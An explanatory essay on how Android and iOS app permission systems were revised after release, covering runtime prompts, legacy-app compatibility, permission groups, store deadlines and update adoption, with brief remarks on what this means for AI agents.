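# How phone permission systems were revised after release, and what that implies for AI agents

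## What a phone permission consists of and who can change it

A phone permission is a rule that lets an app access one kind of data, such as contacts or location, or take one kind of action, such as recording sound. The phone's operating system enforces this rule. Google's Android and Apple's iOS both run each app in a sandbox, which isolates it from other apps and from most of what is on the phone. A permission is a limited exception to that isolation.

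Phone permission rules have changed a good deal since the first app stores opened in 2008. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) traces Android's move from "all-or-none access", where a person had to accept everything on an app's list or go without the app, to a separate choice about each sensitive resource. Google and Apple made such changes while people were already using their systems. Android alone had more than 2.5 billion monthly active devices by 2019 (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, *The Android Platform Security Model*).

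An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out tasks such as editing files or sending email. Like a phone app, it needs rules about what it may access and when it must ask first, because it works with a person's data and accounts and can misread an instruction or follow one that a stranger has planted in a web page.

### A weather app asks for location

A free weather app might use its user's location to show the local forecast. Seven parts of the permission system affect whether the app gets that location, and no single party controls all of them.

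The lowest layer of a location permission is the data it protects, the phone's position, which the phone works out from satellite signals, nearby Wi-Fi networks and cell towers. The maker of the operating system decides which data require a permission, as Radway, Robert and colleagues explain in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026). Google's *9.1. Permissions*, part of the compatibility rules for companies that build Android phones, counts the identity of a Wi-Fi network or cell tower as location data too, since either can reveal where a phone is. Phone makers may add their own permissions, but they may not omit, alter or ignore any of Google's.

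The app can get sensor data only by calling a function in the programming interface, the set of commands that the operating system offers to apps. The function returns coordinates, an error or nothing. The operating system maker writes these functions and decides which permission each one needs. The app's developer can only choose whether to call them.

The developer first has to declare what the app might request. On Android the declaration is a line in the manifest, a file inside the app that the store and the phone both read. According to Google's *Permissions on Android*, the store lists low-risk permissions, called install-time permissions, on the app's page, and the system grants them automatically when the user installs the app. Location is a runtime permission, which the app has to request while running and the user can refuse or later withdraw. Apple also makes the developer write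 a sentence explaining the request, and its store rejects apps that lack one. So the developer writes the declaration, but the operating system maker and the store decide what it must contain.

Now the user opens the weather app and taps "local forecast". The app calls the request function, and a prompt appears. The operating system draws this dialog, because a dialog drawn by the app could show anything. On an iPhone the developer's sentence goes into it and one of three answers comes out, which Apple's *requestWhenInUseAuthorization()* sets out for developers:

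- "Allow While Using App" gives access that does not expire.
- "Allow Once" gives access that ends when the app is no longer in use.
- "Don't Allow" refuses, and the app cannot ask again.

Android's prompt offers a similar choice, but Radway and colleagues point out that it names only the resource and gives no reason. The developer chooses when to ask, and Google advises waiting until the user does something that clearly needs the data. AICP's *Android permissions for system developers*, a copy of the guide for people who work on Android itself, says that the dialogs are there to confirm what the user already expects, and that a refusal probably means the app asked for something unexpected. The guide also forbids alternative permission screens, so a phone maker cannot replace the prompt with its own.

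The phone stores the user's answer as a grant, which records the permission, its scope (what it covers) and its duration. Android keeps a separate record for each app and each user of the phone, and notes whether the user made the choice or the system set it by default. On an iPhone, a one-time grant reverts to "not determined", so the prompt can appear again at the next use. Users can change a grant in the settings, although few do, according to the guide. The operating system maker can also change it. According to Google's *Tristate location permissions*, upgrading a phone to Android 10 changed an existing location grant from "on" to "only while in use" without any action by the user.

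Each time the weather app requests the phone's location, the operating system checks whether the app has been granted permission. The check runs in the system service that holds the location, because an app's code can't be relied on to enforce its own limits. It takes the app's identity and the name of the permission and returns yes or no. The app isn't always notified of a refusal. If the user switches to another app, and the weather app has no background access (access while it is not in use), the location service stops sending positions. The weather app can't distinguish this from a lost satellite signal. Only the operating system maker can change how the check works.

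The store's rules apply to the app before it reaches the phone. The developer submits the app with a statement of what data it collects and who else receives it, and the store publishes the app or rejects it. Google and Apple write the rules for their own stores and can tighten them without changing the software on any phone. Google Play, for example, requires new apps and updates to declare a recent target version, which is the Android version the developer built the app for. But neither store can see what happens on a developer's servers, and the permission system no longer controls the coordinates once the weather app has sent them there. Google tells developers that it "cannot make determinations" for them about how they handle user data.

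### Why a revision is harder than a first design

Mayrhofer and colleagues, who work on Android at Google, call this arrangement multi-party consent. An action goes ahead only if the user, the developer and the platform all agree to it. The user agrees by answering a prompt, and the developer agrees through the app's code. This causes problems for revisions because the code is already on people's phones when the terms change.

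If the weather app's developer wrote it when users could not refuse location to an installed app, it is a legacy app, meaning one built for the rules that applied before a revision. It has no code to handle a refusal, so it can crash if it receives an error instead of coordinates. Largely for this reason, Android's engineers had to add the silent no, which protects the user's data and keeps the old app running.

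Permission changes also break apps under active development. *Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines 199 permission faults from the issue trackers of open-source projects and 135 discussions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. In one discussion, a developer could not work out why an app's Bluetooth scanning failed only on Android 10, which had begun to require background location access for it. More than 18,000 people had viewed the question, which suggests that the change caught out many others. Between Android 6.0 and 7.0, the link between function and permission changed in 22 places, and Wang and colleagues found 6,284 apps on the code-hosting site GitHub that used the affected functions. Google usually introduces a warning in one Android release and enforces the change only in the next.

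A new permission rule in the operating system has no effect on older phones that never receive it. Solanki and colleagues found that at least seven Android versions have been in active use at any time since 2014, and they see no incentive for manufacturers to move their phones to new versions faster. Developers therefore have to support several sets of permission rules at once.

The weather app is free, and its developer may make part of their income by selling users' locations. Radway and colleagues recount the case of Gravy Analytics, which collected location data from roughly a billion devices. The US Federal Trade Commission sanctioned the company in 2024 for collecting and selling such data even where users had not consented. Hackers who broke into the company in 2025 took terabytes of location records gathered through thousands of apps, including Candy Crush and Tinder. Larger and more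 respectable businesses also depend on access. In its 2025 annual filing to US regulators, Meta named "reduced availability of data signals" as a significant risk to its advertising business. Nobody yet earns a living from this access when a company designs its first permission system, but by the time the company revises it, somebody does, and they may have lawyers to contest the changes.

### Who controls the updates

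Apple makes both the iPhone and its operating system. According to Reisinger (2016), Apple can send users a new version without relying on anyone else, while Google has to persuade phone makers to adopt a new version of Android and then hope that mobile carriers pass it on.

Google has many phone makers to persuade. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe hundreds of manufacturers and tens of thousands of device types, some from companies with little technical expertise that relabel hardware made by others. Google has strong control over how these phones behave once they run a given version, because a manufacturer must pass Google's compatibility tests to advertise a device as Android, and those tests help enforce the permission rules. But anyone may build a device on Android's open-source code without asking Google, and manufacturers have to do work to get a new version onto phones they have already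 sold.

Android 16, for example, went first to Google's own Pixel phones. Samsung released its first Android 16 update in September 2025, and smaller brands followed late in the year, according to Schoon's *Android 16 is on 7.5% of devices in latest distribution numbers update*. The 7.5% figure is from December 1, 2025. *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (Sharma, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Android 16 had reached 25.4% of devices and was the most widely used version. Android 17, released in June, was on 1% of devices, and 43.6% still ran Android 13 or older.

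On the iPhone the same process takes months. Nine months after iOS 26 launched, Apple reported that it was on 79% of active iPhones, slightly below the figure for iOS 18 a year before (Moussie (2026), *iOS 26 est installé sur 79 % des iPhone actifs*). A Czech technology site estimated from its tracking system that iOS 27, which Apple previewed in June 2026, was on 60.7% of iPhones by December 5 (Vaculík (2026), *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*). Apple's advantage is large, but about a fifth of active iPhones still lacked iOS 26 after nine months.

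### Four dates for timing a revision

We compare revisions using four dates. The first public warning is the earliest known date on which anyone, whether a researcher, a journalist, a regulator or the company itself, publicly described the fault that the revision addresses. The announcement is the day the operating system maker made its planned change public. The release is the day the first version containing the change became available to ordinary users. Near-full coverage is the date when the revised rule applies in practice to about nine in ten of the devices or apps in use.

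The company controls the announcement and the release but only partly controls coverage, so the release and coverage dates can be years apart. Android 10, released in September 2019, let users allow location access "only while the app is in use". Google applied this option to every app on the phone, whatever its target version, so coverage depended only on how many phones ran Android 10 or later. The shares in Schoon's table for December 2025 add up to 90.8% of devices on those versions. Near-full coverage had taken about six years, or a little less.

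A rule that depends on an app's target version can take even longer to spread, because a new phone running a legacy app may still apply the old rule to it. Full coverage then requires both phones and apps to be replaced, each at its own rate.

The adoption figures also miss some of the phones that matter most here. Google counts devices that contacted its Play Store during a seven-day period. Apple's June 2026 figures cover devices that made an App Store transaction on a single day, June 7, according to *iOS 26 adoption grows, but still lags slightly behind iOS 18* (Mendes, 2026). Both counts reasonably leave out old phones sitting in drawers, but they also leave out old phones in daily use whose owners never open the store. Google's count also excludes every Android phone sold without its store.

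## Why Android stopped asking for every permission at installation

From 2008 to 2015, Android asked for an app's permissions once, in an all-or-nothing list that appeared just before installation. Android 6.0, released in October 2015, moved the sensitive permissions from that list to prompts that appear while the app is running. *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions* (Lake, 2015), a post on Google's developer blog, called this one of the largest changes to the permission model.

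### An all-or-nothing list

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) describes the permission list that users saw before installing an app in 2011. An app's first page in the Android Market, Google's store at the time, had a description, user reviews and a "Download" button. Pressing the button opened a second page listing the permissions the app requested. Large headings gave broad categories such as "Personal information", smaller labels beneath them gave the specific permission, such as "Read contact data", and tapping a label opened a longer explanation. The user could accept everything or cancel. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions, and about 90% of apps requested at least one. Google did not review apps before publishing them, so users had to rely on the list for much of their protection.

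CommonsWare's *Android 6.0's Runtime Permissions System*, a set of training slides for developers, points out that users could withdraw a permission only by uninstalling the app. Developers also complained, because they could not mark a permission as optional. An app with one rarely used camera feature had to request camera access from every user, and the list of permissions grew long enough to put people off.

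In its early documentation, Google justified asking only once by arguing that people who see too many prompts start to accept all of them. This habit, now called approval fatigue, later became a problem for the makers of AI agents too. According to Felt and Ha's team, research on other security dialogs supported the worry, because people in the middle of a task tend to click through whatever interrupts it. A single list before installation was supposed to reach people at a calmer moment.

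### Apps that asked for more than they used

The permission list could be useful only if it matched what apps did. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, tested this on 940 apps from the Android Market. They first had to work out which functions needed which permissions, because Google's documentation gave this for only 78. They altered Android 2.2 to record every permission check, ran automated tests on its programming interface, and found 1,259 functions that required a permission. They then built Stowaway, a tool that compared the functions in an app's code with the permissions in its manifest.

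About a third of the apps requested permissions they did not need. The team checked 40 apps by hand and confirmed 17 of the 18 that the tool had flagged. More than half of the offending apps had just one unnecessary permission, and only 6% had more than four.

Much of the unnecessary requesting came from developers' confusion. Among apps that requested the camera permission without needing it, 81% took pictures through the phone's own camera app, which already had the permission. Other developers copied wrong advice from message boards or chose permissions whose names sounded right. Google's update rules also gave developers a reason to request any permission they might need later in the first version, because an update that requested a new permission did not install automatically.

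Felt and colleagues took the small excess of permissions as a sign that developers were trying to request the right ones, and thought this supported install-time lists. The excess still counts against the list as a warning, because each unnecessary item made the list longer and gave users more practice in accepting permissions that sounded dangerous.

### How few people read the list

In the 2012 study, the researchers tested whether users read the permission requests shown at installation. They used two methods so that they could check the results of each against the other. In September 2011, 308 Android users in the United States and Canada answered an online survey advertised inside apps. The following month, 25 people in the San Francisco area met the researchers in a coffee shop and installed a parking finder and a coupons app on their own phones. These participants believed that the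 study was about how people choose apps.

In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said that they had looked at permissions before their last download. The share was almost the same in the coffee shop, where four of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess looked at the permissions. Another ten knew about the list but did not look, and ten did not know that it existed. Three of those who knew about it said that they used to read it but had stopped.

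Few of the survey respondents understood the labels either. Each answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only eight of 302 people got all three right. An answer counted only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one, though about half of all answers were at least partly correct. In the coffee shop, the researchers asked a simpler question, whether an app on the participant's own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. One of those who got it wrong had some experience of programming for Android. The list named only the permissions an app had, so users would have needed to know all the others to work out what the app could not do.

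Felt and colleagues did find five people, a fifth of the group, who paid some attention to permissions and understood them fairly well. The researchers hoped such people might warn others through reviews. They advised against letting users accept or refuse permissions one by one until users understood them better, because people who could not interpret the list would not make better choices about its items. They also doubted that prompts during use would help, though Google later chose that remedy. They suggested looking for designs without dialogs instead.

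### What users would have blocked

Users approved permissions at installation, but most access happened long afterwards. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) modified Android 4.1 to record each time an app used a permission. For a week, 36 people used phones with this version as their main phones, which produced 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Three quarters of the requests occurred when the user had no sign that the app was running, most of them while the screen was off.

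Many of these requests were harmless, such as checks on whether the phone was online. Location requests were more serious. Android displayed an icon when an app used the satellite receiver, but apps usually got the phone's position from cell towers, Wi-Fi networks or stored readings, so the icon appeared for 0.04% of location requests.

The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week the participants looked at their own screenshots, learned what the app had requested then, and said whether they would have blocked it. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and the group would have blocked 149 of 423 (35%). In about half of these cases they thought the app did not need the data for its task, and in about a third they considered the data private. They would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could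 see or hear running and 43% of requests from apps in the background.

These were opinions about past events, and the participants lost nothing by choosing to block. Someone who has to give up a working feature may decide differently. But the install-time list had given users no way to act on such preferences except by removing the app.

### A control that appeared and vanished

For a few months in 2013, some Android users could switch off single permissions for an app already on the phone, using a hidden settings screen in Android 4.3 called App Ops. Small launcher apps in Google's store opened it. In December the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, published a post praising the feature. The group's technology projects director, Peter Eckersley, gave the example of installing the music-recognition app Shazam without letting it track the user's location,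 as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Provides Android Privacy, Then Takes it Away* recounts.

Readers then told EFF that Android 4.4.2, which had come out that week, no longer had App Ops. EFF installed the update, confirmed this, and published a retraction the next day. When Infosecurity Magazine's reporter tried one of the launcher apps on 4.4.2, the phone's settings crashed.

Google told EFF that it had released App Ops by accident, that the feature was experimental and that it could break some apps. EFF was suspicious of this explanation and argued that, even if it were true, Google should have improved the feature and kept it. EFF proposed that when a user refused a permission, apps written for existing versions of Android should receive fake data, such as a false location or an empty address book, so that they could keep running. For apps written for the next version, it proposed that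 Google define an error that meant "refused" and expect developers to handle it.

Google's worry about breakage had some basis. An earlier research system, AppFence, had also let users withhold data or substitute fake data, and Wijesekera and colleagues note that it broke functions in a third of the apps tested. Fake data evidently didn't prevent all breakage. Even so, the removal left users in a bad position, because 4.4.2 also fixed security faults, and users could keep the control only by going without those fixes.

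### How Android 6.0 asks

Under the permission system introduced in 2015, apps had to expect that users would sometimes refuse a permission. For example, an app that reads text messages to fill in login codes goes through the following steps if it was built for Android 6.0 and runs on a phone with that version.

1. The developer declares the permission to read text messages in the manifest, as before. Installation goes ahead without any question about it.
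2. When the user reaches the login screen, the app checks whether it has the permission. Google tells developers to repeat this check every time, since the user may have changed the setting since the last one.
3. If the permission is missing, the app calls a request function and Android displays the prompt.
4. Android returns the answer to a function that the developer has written for the purpose. After a yes, the app reads the code. After a no, a well-made app lets the user type it in.
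5. The user can withdraw the permission later in the phone's settings. Android then stops the app if it is running, so that it cannot carry on as though nothing had changed.

Another Android function returns "true" if the user has refused a permission before but has not blocked further requests. Lake suggests that the developer then explain why the app needs the data. From the second prompt onwards, the user can tick "Don't ask again", which keeps the permission denied unless they change the setting themselves.

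The new rules also cover preinstalled apps, according to the Android Open Source Project's documentation for phone makers. Legacy apps still listed their permissions at installation, but users could now withdraw those permissions too. When they did, the affected functions returned made-up or empty results, behaviour that CommonsWare compares to App Ops. Android 6.0 treated old and new apps differently, much as EFF had proposed less than two years earlier.

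Most of the extra work fell to developers. Under the old model, an installed app could assume it had every permission it listed, but now it had to handle a missing permission at any point. Wang and colleagues found 11 types of fault in how apps did this, some of which came from third-party code libraries. They also tested three tools designed to detect such faults automatically. None could detect all 11 types, and the tools raised many false alarms.

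### What permission groups let through

Google sorted related permissions into groups, and in Android 6.0 the user's answer to one prompt covers a whole group. The new system has nine groups, according to Material Design's *Android permissions*, part of Google's guidance for designers. Contacts are one group and text messages another.

Google had begun grouping permissions in its app store a year earlier, in June 2014, when it arranged Android's 145 permissions into 13 categories on the installation screen, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2014). Google presented this as a simplification, but it also meant that once a user had accepted a category, a new version of the app could use other permissions in that category without further approval. SecurityWeek relayed experts' warnings that this made automatic updates riskier.

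Android 6.0 kept this rule. Suppose the user lets the login-code app read text messages, and the developer adds permission to send them in a later version. Both permissions belong to the same group, so Android grants the new one without a prompt. If a criminal buys the app or breaks into it, it can then text expensive numbers at the user's expense. This example comes from *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, by Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), who tested the rule on phones with Android 16. They installed an app that requested one permission from a group, granted it, then updated the app to a version that requested a second permission from the same group. No new dialog appeared for any group they tested.

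A 2026 study compared successive versions of 2.2 million apps and found that 17% had added a permission from a group they already used. *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (2020) had found a similar share in 2.9 million app releases, and reported that apps used more than half of the permissions they gained this way. The 2026 figure is based on the permissions apps declared in their manifests, so it counts apps that could gain access without asking the user again. On a given phone, Android would grant the second permission automatically only if the user had already granted the first. Most of the additions were probably innocent. Apps that antivirus programs flagged as malicious added permissions within a group more often than other apps did, but the difference was moderate, with an odds ratio of 1.35.

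According to Google's current documentation, permission groups reduce the number of dialogs. Google once gave the same reason for the installation list. But a notice after an update might take very little of users' attention. Akanji and colleagues wrote a small app that told the user whenever an update added a permission within a group the user had already approved. During 96 days on one phone, it reported 23 such additions, about one every four days. One phone is weak evidence, but the figure does not suggest that users would get a large number of warnings.

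The settings screen generally offers one switch for each permission group, so a user who is happy to let an app read their messages cannot stop it from sending them without also blocking reading. If an update adds a permission to a group the user has already allowed, the user can remove it only by revoking the whole group.

### Who pushed for the change

Google explained the change mainly in terms of convenience. Lake first says that people can install an app without accepting a list of permissions, which makes it easy for them "to get directly into your app", and that a new permission no longer holds up an update. Five months later, Smith and Hogben (2016), in *Marshmallow and User Data*, told developers that they could now explain each request in context, "without scaring users with a long list of requests". They also wrote about trust, warning that careless handling of permissions could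 make users feel that an app did not care about them. Easier installation, smoother updates and user trust are therefore documented motives, but neither post mentions a regulator, a campaign or Apple.

The case for other influences rests on the timing of earlier research and its resemblance to the new design. Researchers published measurements of the list's failure in July 2012, more than three years before Android 6.0 came out. That year, Felt and several colleagues also proposed a way to divide permissions. As Wijesekera and colleagues summarise it, Android would grant most permissions automatically and ask during use for 12 that involved matters such as location and text messages. Android 6.0 follows the same outline. Wijesekera's field study cannot have prompted the change, since it appeared in August 2015 and already discusses Google's plan.

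EFF's proposal for old and new apps also resembles what Google built, though Google's engineers faced the same compatibility problem and could have arrived at the same solution independently. The US Federal Trade Commission had recommended in a February 2013 staff report that phone platforms obtain consent when an app first seeks sensitive data such as location, but Google had no legal duty to follow that recommendation.

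Competition with the iPhone probably mattered more. Apple already asked about location, contacts and photos one at a time, and EFF called it embarrassing for Google that Apple had solved the problem years earlier. The iPhone also weakened Google's original argument for the list. Millions of people were answering prompts during use, and Wijesekera's team saw no evidence that iPhone location prompts had annoyed users or dulled their attention.

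None of this shows which consideration decided the matter inside Google. The outside criticism helps explain why the list had become hard to defend. Google's interest in quick installs and updates better explains the form of the replacement, especially permission groups, which reduce interruptions for developers but give users less control. Google announced the new model in May 2015 and released it five months later, so most of the delay came before the announcement, when the fault was already public.

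### What people did with the prompts

Google's researchers soon observed the new prompts in ordinary use. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. Participants installed an app on their own phones that asked for their reasons just after they allowed or refused a permission. The researchers told them the study was about app use and did not mention privacy until the end.

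The participants granted 84% of requests, but about half of them refused at least one. They refused access to the microphone most often (23%) and the calendar least often (10%). In 68% of grants, they wanted a feature that needed the permission, and in 10% they agreed partly to make the prompt go away. In 41% of refusals, they thought the app should not need the permission. Many also refused because they could change their minds later, which the old list had never allowed.

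In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) repeated much of this on a larger scale, with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions and about 36,000 decisions over 30-day periods. People who had not expected a request were more than twice as likely to refuse it as people who had. Explanations also seemed to matter, as users refused 15.4% of requests without one and 7.1% of requests with one. Only 15% of apps gave any explanation.

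That last comparison probably overstates the effect. Some apps show their own explanation screen before Android's prompt. If the user declines there, the prompt never appears, so a count of Android's prompts misses the refusal. Cao and colleagues tried to detect such screens. Apps that explain their permission requests may also be better in other ways. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for factors including country and attitudes to privacy, but they did not assign explanations at random.

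People took more part in permission decisions once Android replaced the installation list with prompts during use. With the list, about one person in six looked at the permissions, and refusing them meant doing without the app. With prompts, half of Bonné's participants refused at least one permission within six weeks, and their reasons usually made sense for the app in question. Some of this improvement must come from the timing of the prompts and some from being able to refuse a permission and still use the app, but these field studies cannot separate the two effects.

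The improvement in understanding was less clear. Bonné and colleagues found that people had misgivings about 10% of their grants immediately after making them. At the end of the study, the researchers asked about permissions already in force on each participant's phone and described concretely what they allowed. For the storage permission, for example, they asked how the participant would feel about the app seeing pictures taken with their camera. Participants were "not at all comfortable" in 29% of cases. Some of these grants dated from before the study, and people tend to express more concern in a survey than they act on. But the researchers also suspected that some people had not understood what a permission covered until the question explained it. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better* (2021), which drew on the settings of 4,636 Android users as well as interviews and surveys, also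 found common misunderstandings about runtime permissions and criticised how little information the prompts gave.

A prompt also appears only at the first use. Someone might sensibly let a map app use their location while looking for a restaurant, but in Android 6.0 that answer also let the app use their location in the background at night. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* tested what people expect by showing them slideshows of an imaginary app. Seeing the app use data after a tap did not lead participants to expect it to use the same data later in the background.

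Asking every time was impractical because apps on the phones in Wijesekera's study requested the 12 sensitive permissions an average of 213 times an hour. Wijesekera and colleagues looked at cases where a participant had judged the same app and permission twice. The two answers agreed only 51.3% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would. Agreement rose to 83.5% when the researchers compared only cases in which the app was visible both times or hidden both times. They concluded that Android should ask separately about access in the background.

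## How existing Android apps were brought under the new rules

When Android 6.0 came out in October 2015, existing apps had no code for requesting permissions while running. Google let each developer decide when to move an app to the new rules. A year and a half later, about 60% of the most popular apps had not moved. Google kept tightening the requirements for such apps until 2023.

### When a prompt appears

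Google gives each Android version a number, such as 22 for Android 5.1 and 23 for Android 6.0. Developers write into each app the number of the version it targets. According to *Target Fragmentation in Android Apps*, a 2016 study, an app runs in a compatibility mode when the phone has a newer version of Android than the app targets, so that updating the phone does not suddenly change how the app behaves. Google needed this for small changes too. For example, Android 4.4 began to group alarms together to save battery, which could disrupt an app that needed an alarm at an exact time.

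Google introduced runtime permissions in the same way. According to Lake, users see a prompt only if the app targets API level 23 or higher and the phone runs Android 6.0 or later. Otherwise, they get the old permission list at installation.

| | Phone with Android 5.1 or older | Phone with Android 6.0 or later |
|---|---|---|
| **App targeting 22 or lower** | List at installation, and no way to withdraw a single permission | List at installation, but the user can withdraw single permissions in the settings |
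| **App targeting 23 or higher** | List at installation, and no way to withdraw a single permission | Prompts during use, and the user can withdraw permissions in the settings |

On an old phone, an app that reads the calendar to remind its user of birthdays works much the same before and after it is updated. The updated version checks for the permission before each use, but the check always returns "granted" because the user accepted the whole list of permissions. Google also let developers declare a permission that applies only from Android 6.0 onwards. Users of older phones never see that permission in the list, and the app runs without it. CommonsWare suggests this option for permissions that developers had avoided because they looked too scary.

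On a new phone, the updated version of an app uses the prompts described in the previous section. The old version was harder for Google to handle, because users could now do something its developer had not planned for.

### What a legacy app receives after a withdrawal

Android grants the old birthday app everything on its list at installation, even on a new phone. The user can then open the settings and switch off calendar access. Since an error could crash the app, Android refuses without one:

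1. If the app checks whether it has the permission, the check returns "granted", although the user has withdrawn access. Zhang, in *Make runtime permission check return granted for pre-M apps*, a change to Android's own code, explains that such apps "would never expect the permission to be revoked".
2. When the app requests the appointments, Android looks at a second record, which it keeps separately from the permission. This record holds the user's current choice.
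3. Because the user has switched off access, the calendar returns an empty list and no error.

The user of the birthday app therefore sees no birthdays and no explanation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Android M and Privacy* says that an app blocked from the address book likewise shows the user as having no contacts, and that this is not the cleanest method. Still, the method gave people with older apps most of the new system's control without any work by the developers.

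Withdrawing an older app's access to contacts also broke a feature that needed no permission. An Android app can open the phone's own contacts screen, let the user choose one person, and receive only that person's details. CommonsWare's *Runtime Permissions, ACTION_PICK, and Contacts* (2015), published a week after Android 6.0's release, reports that this works in an app targeting API level 23 even if the user has refused it access to contacts. But an app targeting API level 22 receives nothing about the chosen person once the user has withdrawn access.

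Silent refusal did not prevent every crash. *Permissions*, Google's guide to the 2015 preview of Android 6.0, warned that a blocked function might return empty data, signal an error or otherwise behave unexpectedly. Wang and colleagues list crashes after a user withdraws a permission as one of their 11 types of fault, citing the file-sharing app ownCloud as an example. They write that a legacy app gets an error whenever it calls a function that needs a withdrawn permission. Google's documentation does not support so strong a claim, but crashes were evidently common enough for developers to discuss them.

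### How developers kept the old rules

A developer who preferred the permission list shown at installation could keep it by leaving the app's target version at 22. The app could still receive new features and bug fixes, and for almost three years Google Play accepted even new apps with old targets. The Android news site XDA Developers pointed out in December 2017 that apps could get around runtime permissions this way.

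The best measurement of how many apps moved to the new rules comes from *Intra-Library Collusion* (Taylor, Beresford and Martinovic, 2017), which examined how advertising and analytics companies could combine data from several apps on one phone. To find out whether users could refuse the permissions involved, the researchers checked the target versions of about 15,000 apps, all with more than a million downloads on Google Play. About 40% targeted 23 or higher, and the rest still targeted 22 or lower.

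Most of the apps with old targets were still under development. Their developers had updated 64% of them since Android 6.0 came out, on average 353 days after its release. These updated apps made up about 38% of the whole sample, nearly as many as had adopted runtime permissions. The other 36% of the apps with old targets had received their last update an average of 378 days before the release, so many of them had probably been abandoned.

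Taylor and colleagues concluded that many developers had little incentive to change. They expected less popular apps to lag further behind, since their developers had less money to spend on updates. However, unusually many apps targeted exactly API level 23, which suggests that some developers did want the prompts. Google had offered developers easier installation and smoother updates in return for adopting them.

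Developers had at least two reasons to wait. Updating an app could take a lot of work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *APER*, describe how the developers of K-9 Mail, a well-known email app, discussed support for runtime permissions for almost two years before they had covered the whole process of requesting them. Updating could also reduce advertising income. Advertising code inside an app has the same permissions as the app, and Taylor's team found that such code routinely sent location and other sensitive data with each request for an advert. If users refused those permissions, the adverts could be worth less. The team did not ask developers for their reasons, so their study cannot show how many waited to protect this income rather than because they had other work to do.

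### What broke in apps that moved

Wang and colleagues give the most detailed account of the faults. They identified 11 types of fault from the 135 developer questions, which had 13,919 views each on average, although half had fewer than about 1,700. They then found the 199 examples by searching the issue trackers of 415 popular open-source projects, made up of 300 apps and 115 libraries of ready-made code that developers build into apps. In 71% of the examples the app itself handled permissions wrongly, and the other 29% involved a library.

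One type of library fault comes directly from the target-version rule. A library can declare its own target version, but Android's build tools use the app's when the two conflict. If the developer of a fitness app raises its target but leaves an older library inside it unchanged, the library runs under rules it was not written for. If the library then calls a function that now requires a permission, without first requesting that permission, the whole app can crash even though the developer's own code is correct. Wang and colleagues found this fault in Android-beacon-library, which apps use to detect small Bluetooth transmitters nearby.

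A second type arose when Google changed how permission groups work. In Android 6.0 to 7.1, a user who allowed one permission also gave the app every other permission in the same group that its manifest listed. Some developers relied on this and requested only one permission from each group. From Android 8.0, an app that targets that version receives only the permissions it requests by name. The user still sees no second dialog, but an app that never requests a permission can crash when it tries to use it. Buglife, another project in the study, had this fault.

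Phone makers added further variations. Some Xiaomi phones required the user's consent before an app could display a pop-up window, which standard Android allows automatically. Apps that had never needed to ask for this consent crashed. Android 4.4.4 granted apps every permission they listed, but built-in security software on an Oppo phone running that version blocked permission requests and made an app crash. These faults are hard to find because developers who test on other phones will not see them.

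The most common type of fault, with 48 of the 199 cases (24%), came from later changes in which functions need which permissions. In *APER*, Wang and colleagues traced these changes from Android 6.0 to Android 11, as the number of functions that needed a runtime permission rose from 71 to 218. Of 13,352 popular apps, 61.2% contained a call to at least one function that had changed. This overstates the danger, since many of the calls were in library code that the app may never run. When the researchers left out most library code, they found such calls in 1,051 of 5,387 apps (19.5%), though this stricter count probably misses some real cases.

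The function that appeared most often returns the phone's permanent identity number, which people cannot reset. From Android 6.0 to Android 9, an app could call it if the user had granted access to the phone's status. From Android 10, it needs a permission that Google reserves for system software, so an ordinary app that targets Android 10 gets an error whatever the user chooses. Google changed its mind about some other rules. According to its Android Developers site, Android 10 tied Bluetooth scanning to background location, but Android 12 introduced separate Bluetooth permissions and apps no longer had to request location for this purpose.

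### How Google Play closed the gap

On December 19, 2017, two years and two and a half months after Android 6.0's release, Google announced that its store would stop accepting old targets. Cunningham (2017), in *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come*, explained to developers that only apps targeting 23 or higher gave users full control over data such as contacts and location. The store's first minimum was 26, the number for Android 8.0. It was the first of several steps:

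| Rule took effect | What it covered | Time since Android 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | New apps on Google Play | 2 years 10 months |
| November 2018 | Updates to existing apps on Google Play | 3 years 1 month |
| August 2019 | New apps from any source (a warning only) | 3 years 10 months |
| January 2023 | Apps on Google Play without recent updates, for new users | 7 years 3 months |
| October 2023 | Installation of very old targets on Android 14 | 8 years |

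Developers had about eight months' notice of the first deadline and about eleven months' notice of the second. After November 2018, they could no longer update an app on Google Play, even to fix a bug, while keeping the permission list shown at installation. Because the minimum target API level was 26, developers moving from level 22 had to adapt to several years of changes at once, including the new treatment of permission groups and limits on what apps could do in the background.

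The store rule evidently led many developers to update their apps. *Expanding target API level requirements in 2019*, a follow-up post by Cunningham, reported that more than 150,000 apps had added support for runtime permissions during 2018. Google did not say how many apps still lacked it, or how many developers would have made the change without a deadline. Google may also have delayed the rule because hardly any phones could display the prompts in 2015, so an early deadline would have given developers a lot of work and protected few people.

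The 2018 deadlines did not affect apps that developers had stopped updating. These apps stayed in the store, and anyone who installed one on a new phone still got the old permission list. On April 6, 2022, Vitaldevara (2022), a director of product management at Google Play, announced that Google would hide an app from new users if the Android version it targeted was more than two years behind the latest version and older than the version on their phone. People who had already installed the app could still use and reinstall it.

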